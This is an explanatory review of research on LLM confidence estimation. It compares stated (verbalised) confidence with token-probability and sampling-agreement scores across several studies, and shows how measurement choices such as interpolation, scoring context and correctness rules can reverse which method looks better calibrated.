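Bunching is a practical problem for a system that withholds its least confident answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) studied this in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, using Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four classification tasks. SST-2 and SST-5 involve classifying film reviews by sentiment, with two and five possible labels respectively. The other two tasks involve classifying Yahoo! Answers questions by topic and Amazon products by relevance to a search.

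On SST-2, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave 95% in more than half of its replies. Suppose the answers a system keeps must be at least 98% accurate. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the answers, and the rest are 97.9% accurate. The next threshold rejects 39.7%, and the rest are 98.7% accurate. No threshold gives a result in between, because answers with the same score must be kept or rejected together.

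Such gaps also affect the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. A few distinct scores give only a few points on the curve, and the area depends on how the points are joined. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between neighbouring points, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next threshold.

For the ten answers graded earlier, five at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, accuracy is 0.6 with no rejection, 0.8 once the system rejects the five at 0.6, and 1 by convention when it rejects everything. Connecting these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.80, while using steps gives 0.70.

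If all ten answers have the same score of 0.6, the curve has only its two end points. The area under it is 0.60 with steps, but 0.80 with a straight line. Linear interpolation therefore gives the useless constant score as large an area as the original scores, because the line includes a rise in accuracy that no threshold can produce.

Stepwise interpolation can slightly underrate a system, since the system could break ties at random and reject only some of the answers scored 0.6. That would give the original scores an area of about 0.74, while the constant would stay at 0.60.

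Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area both ways for five methods. The results below are averages over the four tasks for Qwen3-32B. Token counts include input and output, and are relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | Share of scores in the five most common values | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four samples | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0× |
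| Stated confidence, one guess | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3× |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8× |
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0× |

Sampling agreement ranks best when the area is computed with straight lines between points and worst when it is computed with steps. With four samples it can take at most four values, so it has the most ties and gains the most from straight lines. The token probability of the label has almost no ties, so its area is the same either way. This token probability beats a single stated confidence with steps and loses to it with straight lines, so a choice that many papers never mention can decide which kind of confidence appears better. The stated confidence has the higher AUROC, at 0.661 compared with 0.623 for the token probability.

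Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the published code of several earlier studies used linear interpolation or something close to it. Many researchers calculate the area under a curve with a general-purpose function that joins points with straight lines by default.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interface did not return token probabilities, gave similar results, with sampling agreement falling from first to fourth of four methods. The bunching persisted when both models reasoned before answering, and when the prompt asked for confidence from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100. The shorter scale barely changed the stepwise area for a single stated confidence, which was 0.716 for Qwen3-32B.

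### Weighting the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written, as well as the digit it did write. Suppose a model has written "0." and is about to add one digit, with a probability of 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 7 and 0.1 for 5. Its most likely reply is 0.9, but the weighted average is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

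A second answer might also get a stated confidence of 0.9, but with a probability of 0.95 for the digit 9 and 0.05 for 7, which gives a weighted score of 0.89. Both answers have the same stated confidence, but the second has the higher weighted score.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the method takes a weighted average of the tens digit and another of the units digit. If $t_d$ and $u_d$ are the probabilities of the digit $d$ in the tens and units places, the score is

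$$\text{conf} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,(10\,t_d + u_d).$$

This is an approximation, because the units digit depends on the tens digit before it. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.6 of writing 95 and 0.4 of writing 80. The true average is 89. If the model writes 95, the program receives only the probabilities for a units digit that follows a 9, where 5 is certain. It adds 5 to the tens-digit average of 86 and gets 91. Calculating the exact figure would require running the model again for each possible tens digit, which is hard through ordinary interfaces. The method also needs a model that treats each digit as one token and an interface that returns the alternative tokens.

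With Qwen3-32B, digit weighting raised the stepwise area from 0.713 for a single stated confidence to 0.736, without using more tokens. Averaging four stated confidences gave 0.734 but used four times as many tokens. On SST-2, digit weighting increased the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of its answers instead of 39.7%.

Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. AUROC, which penalises ties less heavily, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and asking for two guesses did better, at 0.689. With linear interpolation the gain would probably have disappeared, because that method gives a single stated confidence an area of 0.758, while digit-weighted scores have so few ties that their area should stay near 0.736. Digit weighting also barely changed calibration, with ECE going from 0.235 to 0.234, because a model that puts most of its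 probability on high numbers also has a high average.

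## Which of the two has been better calibrated in direct comparisons?

Researchers have compared verbalised and token-probability confidence directly since 2023, and neither has been consistently better calibrated. In the first large comparison, verbalised confidence did better than a score based on repeated sampling rather than logits. In later studies, researchers used token probabilities directly and more often found them better calibrated, although verbalised confidence sometimes ranked the answers better. The results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

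### Stated confidence against repeated sampling, 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on short factual questions: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

"Just Ask for Calibration" (Tian et al., 2023) compared stated confidence with what it calls the model's conditional probability. Many of the models did not return token probabilities, so the paper estimated this by asking each question ten times and using the most common answer's share of the ten as the confidence. It used this measure of sampling agreement even for Llama 2, whose logits are openly available. The paper's first figure labels these scores "log probabilities", so it is easy to mistake the result for evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than logits.

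The table gives the ECE for sampling agreement, stated confidence with one guess, and stated confidence with four guesses, in that order. In both stated-confidence versions, the model gave its guesses and probabilities in a single reply.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
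| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With one guess, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cases. With four guesses it won 14, and the remaining case was almost a tie. Much of the advantage on SciQ came from the extra guesses. GPT-3.5's ECE there was only slightly better than sampling agreement with one guess (0.234 against 0.256), but fell to 0.065 with four. (Tian and colleagues describe the gaps in their ECE as "(squared)", so their values may not be on the same scale as those in other papers.)

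The result also depended on the prompt format. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its confidence in a second turn, its ECE on SciQ rose to 0.340, worse than that of sampling agreement.

Sampling agreement had some disadvantages in this test. TruthfulQA's questions invite consistent errors, which sampling agreement cannot detect. For the Claude models, Tian and colleagues kept the default sampling settings, which leave out the least likely tokens and so make samples agree more often than the model's full probabilities would imply. Using only 10 samples probably mattered less, because doubling the number to 20 for GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration.

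Stated confidence had much less of an advantage at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, which Tian and colleagues measured with the area under an accuracy-rejection curve. Stated confidence with one guess had the larger area in only 8 of the 15 cases. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, its area was 0.937, against 0.950 for sampling agreement, even though its ECE was less than a third as large. For Claude 1, its area was smaller on all three question sets, including TriviaQA (0.839 against 0.915). However, the area also depends on accuracy, and the most common of ten answers may be right more often than a single answer, so sampling agreement could have a larger area without ranking answers better.

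Brier scores were similarly mixed. After temperature scaling, sampling agreement had the better Brier score on TriviaQA for four of the five models. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was better for all five.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, got a different result for GPT-3.5. They used five sets of questions: maths word problems from GSM8K, questions about dates, yes-or-no questions that need several facts, questions on professional law, and questions on business ethics. The model reasoned step by step before answering. They compared the confidence it stated in one reply with the agreement among five replies.

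Sampling agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.187 compared with 0.250. The difference was larger for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, where sampling agreement had an average AUROC of 0.730 and stated confidence 0.564. On GSM8K, sampling agreement reached an AUROC of 0.927, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.548.

Asking for several guesses again helped, lowering the average ECE of stated confidence to 0.178, slightly better than sampling agreement. But this prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K was only 22.8%, compared with 80.3% for the step-by-step prompt. The two methods' confidence scores therefore came from very different sets of answers. Sampling agreement still ranked its answers better on average, with an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.652 for stated confidence.

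A constant confidence score can have a low ECE. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly and stated 100% confidence every time, which gives an ECE of 0.064.

### Reading the token probabilities, 2023–2024

Xiong and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using actual token probabilities on the same five sets of questions. They tested only GPT-3, an older model whose interface returned these probabilities. They computed three scores: the product of the token probabilities over the whole response, the geometric mean of those probabilities, and the probability of just the tokens that gave the final answer, such as "35" at the end of a worked solution.

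The probability of the answer tokens usually beat stated confidence. Across two prompts and five question sets, it had the lower ECE in 7 of 10 cases and the higher AUROC in 9. Neither method did well, though. With the prompt that asked for several guesses, answer-token probability had an average ECE of 0.43 and an average AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.52 and 0.54 for stated confidence.

The product over the whole response had some of the lowest ECEs, mainly because its scores were low and GPT-3 was usually wrong. On GSM8K, with the several-guesses prompt, its ECE was 0.077, compared with 0.774 for stated confidence. The ECE of a score that is always zero equals the model's accuracy, and GPT-3 answered only 11.5% of these questions correctly, so scoring every answer zero would have given an ECE of 0.115. With step-by-step reasoning, the responses were so long that the product was almost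 zero, and its ECE rose to 0.523 as accuracy rose to 52.3%.

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of confidence on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. It tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The prompt asked for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". The logit-based measure was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in the same reply.

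To compare this number with a one-word verdict, they had to turn it into a verdict. They used 20% of the questions to find the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and counted answers above it as certain. On the remaining questions, they measured how often each kind of verdict was correct, meaning "certain" for a right answer or "uncertain" for a wrong one.

| Model | Stated verdict | Token probability with fitted threshold | Always "uncertain" |
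|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.704 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.626 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.518 | 0.655 | 0.598 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.525 | 0.674 | 0.577 |

The last column follows from the models' accuracy. Llama 2 answered 29.6% of the questions correctly, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would match the outcome 70.4% of the time. Token probabilities beat this by only two percentage points. The stated verdicts did worse than the constant label for all four models, because the models said "certain" far too often.

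The fitted threshold accounts for much of this difference. It adjusts the level of caution to these particular questions, and the stated verdict got no such correction. A single threshold would not work everywhere, since Ni and colleagues found that the best value varied considerably between question sets. Llama 2's verdicts did contain some information, as it was right 34% of the time when it said "certain" and 9% of the time when it said "uncertain".

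The evidence for token probabilities was clearer in questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is A's mother?" GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 57.8% correctly, so calling every answer "certain" would match the outcome 57.8% of the time. The model's stated verdict matched the outcome 62.0% of the time, and token probabilities with a fitted threshold matched it 76.7% of the time. For the reverse questions, which name a parent and ask for a child, token probabilities matched the outcome 88.2% of the time, but the model got most of these questions wrong, so calling every answer "uncertain" would have matched it 86.8% of the time.

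Agreement with the outcome does not measure calibration. Ni and colleagues also compared the scores without a threshold and found that token probabilities generally correlated more strongly with correctness than verbalised confidence did.

### Eighty models on one test, 2025

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison, which tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each reply contained a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt also asked the model to hedge its answer in words if it was unsure.

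Tao and colleagues took up to three confidence scores from each reply. The first was the stated number. The second was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, for models that returned them. For the third, they removed the stated number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the remaining text sounded, using cues such as "probably" and "might".

The hedging score did best on average, with both a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the other two. The comparison between stated numbers and token probabilities varied by model, as these results show:

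| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token | ECE, hedging | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.177 | 0.091 | 0.162 | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.183 | 0.712 | 0.615 | 0.729 |
| Grok 3 | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
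| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |

The split was clearest among OpenAI's models. For all five that returned token probabilities (GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), the token probabilities had lower ECE, but the stated confidence had higher AUROC. Token probabilities would therefore suit a developer who wants to show users a probability, while stated confidence would suit one who wants to decide which answers to check first.

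The ECE results did not hold for other model families. Stated confidence was much better calibrated for Grok 3. It also had the lower ECE for five of the seven Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. The choice of bins probably does not explain these results, since Tao and colleagues got very similar ones with a version of ECE that adapts the bins to the scores.

GPT-4.1 answered 79% of the questions correctly. If each score was overconfident throughout its range, the model's stated confidence averaged about 97% and its token score about 87%. The token score was closer to the model's accuracy, which lowers ECE, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the tokens averaged into that score came from the explanation, so a score based only on the answer letter might have given a different result.

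The hedging score's success also calls for caution. Qwen3-0.6B's stated numbers were nearly useless for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.526, but its hedging score reached 0.763. Tao and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the judge gave these replies low confidence. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the score was partly detecting a failure to follow instructions. The judge also had access to the question and the explanation, so its rating may have reflected its own assessment of the answer. The researchers tested the judge's reading of hedging words only on a small scale.

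Tao and colleagues dropped replies that contained no usable answer or confidence, an average of 17% of the total. The results therefore cover only the questions on which a model followed the format, which may be easier than the rest.

For each of the seven Qwen3 models, sampling agreement, the share of ten further samples that agreed with the original answer, had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than either stated confidence or token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B, sampling agreement had an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.228 for stated confidence and 0.149 for token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.817, compared with about 0.69 for each of the other two.

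### Long answers and newer open models, 2026

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, studied much longer answers. They asked up to 20 open-weight models science and maths questions and collected 685,000 responses. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens for simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 for GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions designed to be hard to look up.

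For multiple-choice questions, the models received each option in a separate prompt and reasoned about whether it was correct. For calculations, they worked towards a number. Müller and colleagues then applied four confidence scores to the same stored responses: stated confidence, P(True), agreement among ten sampled responses, and claim-conditioned probability. To compute claim-conditioned probability, they used an entailment model to separate likely alternatives to each token that kept the meaning from those that contradicted it, then multiplied the resulting token scores.

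Only sampling agreement was well calibrated. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was mostly high and did not correlate with accuracy. The gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the response was right. Claim-conditioned probability was nearly zero for every long response because it is a product over many tokens.

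This counts against stated confidence, but it does not show whether token probabilities are better calibrated. The test of long responses did not include the simplest token score, the probability of the final answer after the reasoning. Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters in a separate experiment that did not include stated confidence.

One of the summary measures Müller and colleagues used may also make stated confidence look worse calibrated than it is. For each model and question set, they computed the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving every non-empty bin the same weight, so a bin with three answers counted as much as one with 3,000. When a model states 95% or 100% nearly every time, this correlation depends heavily on the few answers in the other bins. They also plotted accuracy against confidence and reached the same conclusion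 from the plots.

While developing a fine-tuning method, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on newer models in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They used seven open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3. For MMLU and a four-option version of TruthfulQA, token-probability confidence was the softmax over the four answer letters. In response to a separate prompt, the model gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Both prompts included an instruction not to explain the answer.

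Nikas and colleagues report that token probabilities were consistently better calibrated than stated confidence, by a wide margin. They measured this with smooth ECE, which replaces ECE's bins with a smooth curve. Lettered options are the most favourable setting for token probabilities.

The scoring rules also favoured token probabilities. Nikas and colleagues counted any reply without both a valid answer and a valid confidence as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. The letter-based score could not fail in this way. If 5% of a model's replies were unusable, this rule could add as much as 0.05 to its calibration error. Tao and colleagues dropped such replies, so the two papers' results for stated confidence are not directly comparable.

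Token probabilities were also badly calibrated when the models wrote free-form answers. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have more than one interpretation, Nikas and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Llama 3.3 70B had a smooth ECE of 0.543, and 42.6% of its answers exactly matched a reference answer. A constant confidence of 100% would have had an error of about 0.57, so the token score was hardly better. Exact matching marks a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs, so it made the model look somewhat more overconfident than it was.

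Nikas and colleagues do not treat their result as general. They cite several earlier papers, including Kim and Kang (2026), for the finding that which kind of confidence is better depends on the model and the task.

### The results side by side

The table below lists which score did better in each comparison. None of them includes GPT-5 or any later model in OpenAI's main series.

| Comparison | Score compared with stated confidence | Better calibrated | Better at ranking |
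|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, five chat models | Agreement among 10 samples | Stated, in 12 of 15 cases | Nearly even: stated in 8 of 15 |
| Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3.5, step-by-step prompt | Agreement among 5 samples | Sampling, on 4 of 5 question sets | Sampling, on all 5 |
| Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3 | Probability of the answer tokens | Token, in 7 of 10 cases | Token, in 9 of 10 |
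| Ni and colleagues, four models | Average log-probability of the answer | Not measured | Token, in general |
| Tao and colleagues, five OpenAI models | Geometric mean over the whole response | Token, for all 5 | Stated, for all 5 |
| Tao and colleagues, seven Qwen3 models without reasoning | Geometric mean over the whole response | Stated, for 5 of 7 | Stated for 4, token for 2, one tie |
| Müller and colleagues, long answers | P(True), claim-conditioned probability and sampling agreement | Sampling; the other scores all failed | Not used as a criterion |
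| Nikas and colleagues, seven open models | Softmax over option letters; geometric mean for free-form answers | Token | No winner named |

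## Why do comparisons of the two reach opposite results?

The published comparisons differ in their models, questions, prompts and ways of computing token-probability confidence, and any of these differences could explain why two of them conflict. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the models and their answers the same and changed only how they measured the scores. This alone often changed which kind of confidence did better.

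### One answer in two scoring contexts

An answer's token probabilities depend on the text before it, called the scoring context. Suppose a model writes "1869" after a prompt that asks for a short guess and a probability. A researcher can read the probability of "1869" after that prompt, or after the bare question "What year did the Suez Canal open?" These two probabilities can be far apart, even though the model and the answer are the same.

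Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. This gave 20 settings, one for each pairing of model and question set, with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The models answered in free text, even on SciQ and MMLU, which are normally multiple-choice. Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' prompt to ask for a short guess and a probability in a single reply.

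The researchers then held constant each answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong. They fed the answer back to the model in several contexts and took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities each time. The bare context contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The original context contained the full prompt that had produced the answer, followed by "Guess:".

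They define the gap between the two kinds of confidence as

$$g = M(c_{\text{stated}}, y) - M(c_{\text{token}}, y),$$

where $M$ is a measure such as ECE or AUROC and $y$ is the label. A positive gap favours token probabilities for ECE, where lower is better, and stated confidence for AUROC, where higher is better. Stated confidence and the labels never change, so any shift in the gap comes from the token score.

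| Average over 20 settings | Stated confidence | Token score, bare context | Token score, original context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Moving from the bare context to the original one changed the ECE gap between verbalised and logit-based confidence by 0.287 on average, in one direction or the other. That is almost as large as the gap itself, which averaged 0.304 in the bare context. The change of context also reversed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 settings. In all 8, the 95% confidence intervals ruled out a tie in both contexts.

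On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score from the bare context, but worse than the token score from the original context. Token AUROC was higher in the original context in every setting. The change of context shifted the AUROC gap between stated confidence and the token score by 0.189, more than the gap's average size of 0.145 in the bare context. Which of the two ranked answers better clearly reversed in 8 settings, and in 5 more the reversal could have been noise.

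### Why the token score rises

The mean token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original one. Most of the increase probably comes from the instruction to give only a short guess. A chat model given a bare question may favour a full sentence such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", which leaves little probability for a reply that starts with "1869". The instruction makes the short form much more likely, even if the model is no more confident in the date.

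The original context also has an advantage because it produced the answer. The models picked the most likely token at each step, and those tokens may not be the most likely in another context. To check this, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. When the two answers to a question differed, the one from the original prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other in the original context, but 0.121 lower with the short-guess instruction.

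A higher token score improves calibration only if the model is right often enough. Suppose every answer scores 0.15 in the bare context and 0.73 in the original one. If 70% of the answers are right, the ECE is 0.55 in the bare context and 0.03 in the original one. If only 30% are right, the ECEs are 0.15 and 0.43 respectively, so the bare context gives the better calibrated score.

The results follow this pattern. The mean token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare context and above it in all 20 with the original context. The original context gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, while the bare context gave the lower ECE in every setting where accuracy was below 50%. These differences cancel out when averaged, so the two token scores have almost the same mean ECE.

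Accuracy does not explain the rise in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A possible explanation is that the bare score mixes the model's confidence in its answer with its chance of giving a short reply. Suppose a model that has begun a short reply gives a probability of 0.9 to a right answer on one question and 0.5 to a wrong answer on another. If its chance of a short reply is 0.1 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, the bare scores are 0.09 and 0.15, and the wrong answer ranks higher. Kim and Kang did not test this explanation directly, but it fits what happened when they changed the prompt piece by piece.

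### The instruction matters more than the request for confidence

The original context differs from the bare one in several ways, so the researchers also scored the same answers in intermediate contexts. Each row below differs from the row above it by one change.

| Scoring context | Token AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question, then "Answer:" in the prompt | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.549 |
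| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
| Full request for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.757 |

Asking for a short guess, without asking for a probability, raised token AUROC above the 0.702 of stated confidence. Asking for a probability had a much smaller effect. Adding that request last lowered token AUROC by 0.002 when the reply began with "Guess:" and by 0.033 when it began with "Answer:". The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes, so the total effect cannot be split exactly among the parts of the prompt.

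The shift of 0.287 therefore depends on starting from a bare question. Moving from the short-guess instruction to the original context shifted the ECE gap by only 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, with no clear reversals. A paper that reports only that its token prompt "did not ask for confidence" omits the most important detail, which is whether the prompt was a bare question or included an instruction to give a short guess.

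The shift also appeared in four larger models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, where the average change in the ECE gap ranged from 0.306 to 0.359. The shift was about half as large in the base versions of the five main models, at 0.140, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of their 20 settings. The evidence on base models is weak because three of the five often failed to follow the requested format, leaving only 12% to 37% of their answers usable.

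### Other measurement choices

Kim and Kang varied three more choices. Their default correctness rule accepts an answer that contains a reference answer or is contained in one, and they replaced it with exact matching. They also replaced the geometric mean with the probability of the first token, and ordinary ECE with three estimators that do not use fixed bins. The table gives the average size of the resulting change in the gap. The correctness-rule figures leave out TruthfulQA, where almost no answers matched exactly.

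| Choice | ECE gap, bare context | ECE gap, original context | AUROC gap, bare context | AUROC gap, original context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rule | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Token aggregation | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| ECE estimator | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | – | – |

The scoring context has the largest effect on ECE in the bare context, followed by the correctness rule, token aggregation and the estimator. In the original context, the correctness rule has almost no effect.

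The reason is again whether each score is above or below accuracy. Exact matching lowered average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.39. Suppose stated confidence is always 0.85 and the bare token score is always 0.15. The drop in accuracy then raises the ECE of stated confidence from 0.36 to 0.46 and lowers that of the token score from 0.34 to 0.24, so the gap widens by 0.20. In the original context, where the token score is 0.73, both scores are already above accuracy, so both ECEs rise by 0.10 and the gap stays the same.

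Across the combinations of three scoring contexts and two ways of aggregating tokens, the highest and lowest ECE gaps in a setting differed by 0.336 on average. Which method did better depended on the combination in 9 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC, although some of these reversals may be noise.

A comparison can also overstate how well token probabilities work if a program reads the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. In the original context, this mistake raised token AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer's mean score was 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong, a larger difference than for the model's own answers. This improvement has no practical use, because a system that already had the reference answer would not need a confidence score.

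Lettered options remove much of the effect of scoring context. When the models saw the options for SciQ and MMLU and replied with a letter, changing the scoring context shifted the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap shifted by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The change never altered which confidence measure had the higher AUROC. However, the two contexts were more alike here than in the free-text test, because even the bare context told the model to reply with a letter only.

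### Stated confidence depends on the answer's wording

Stated confidence has its own measurement problems when a model rates an answer that someone else supplies. Kim and Kang placed an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability.

TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models gave the main reference form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. The main form also matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

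The models barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. Across the four question sets, the reference answer got on average only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. On TriviaQA, the wrong answer got slightly more on average when the right one appeared in its alternative form. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, such as the reference answer to a different question, averaging 0.183.

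On questions they had answered incorrectly, the models assigned 0.044 more confidence to their own wrong answer than to another model's. The prompt did not identify the source of either answer, so the difference may reflect agreement with the answer's content rather than a preference for their own answers.

### Recalibrating only one of the scores

A comparison can also favour one measure by correcting only that one. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested four models on 1,000 four-option factual questions. It corrected the token probabilities with temperature scaling, fitted on another 1,000 questions, but its main analyses used stated confidence as the models gave it.

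On those terms, token probabilities were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11 compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. The supplementary results also give the raw token probabilities and a recalibrated version of stated confidence:

| Model | ECE, stated, raw | ECE, token, raw | ECE, stated, recalibrated | ECE, token, recalibrated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
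| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

With both scores raw, stated confidence had the lower ECE for three of the four models. With both recalibrated, it had the lower ECE for all four. (The paper's text gives the recalibrated range as 0.005 to 0.032, although its table has 0.001 for GPT-4o.)

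The recalibrated comparison is also slightly unequal. For stated confidence, the study used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated value with the accuracy of the answers that received it and merges neighbouring values where needed to preserve their order. This can fit the data much more closely than a single temperature.

The very low ECEs also do not make stated confidence more useful than token probabilities, which had the higher AUROC for every model. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.546, so the model's accuracy varied little from one confidence phrase to another. Most of its recalibrated scores are therefore probably close to its overall accuracy of 64%, and so nearly constant.

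### Rewording the prompt or the answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tests smaller wording changes with 10 confidence methods and 11 models. It measures robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of a confidence score across ten wordings of the instruction, counting only wordings that lead to equivalent answers. It calculates stability the same way, but across sampled answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity is how much more the score changes between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

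The table gives the averages for SciQ and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The token score combines the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

| Measure | Token score, SciQ | Stated, SciQ | Token score, PopQA | Stated, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Stability | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
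| Sensitivity | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Across rewordings of the instruction, the token score had a standard deviation of only 0.05 or 0.06. This is consistent with the much larger shift that Kim and Kang found, because every wording here asked for a concise answer. How a prompt asks for a short answer seems to affect the score much less than whether it asks for one.

Stated confidence was more robust and stable, but a model that always writes "95%" would be perfectly robust and stable too. The low sensitivity of stated confidence suggests that it often stayed nearly the same when the answer changed. A simulation in the paper shows why ECE and AUROC can fail to reveal this. A score based only on the question's difficulty, not the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero.

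Stated confidence was highly stable in one test but depended on the form of the answer in the TriviaQA test. These results may differ because the stability test used only answers that the model had sampled itself, while the TriviaQA test compared a form that the models usually wrote with one that they wrote much less often.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for comparisons of the two measures:

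- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answers
- confirmation that the token score and the label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full scoring context, including the chat formatting and the point where the answer begins
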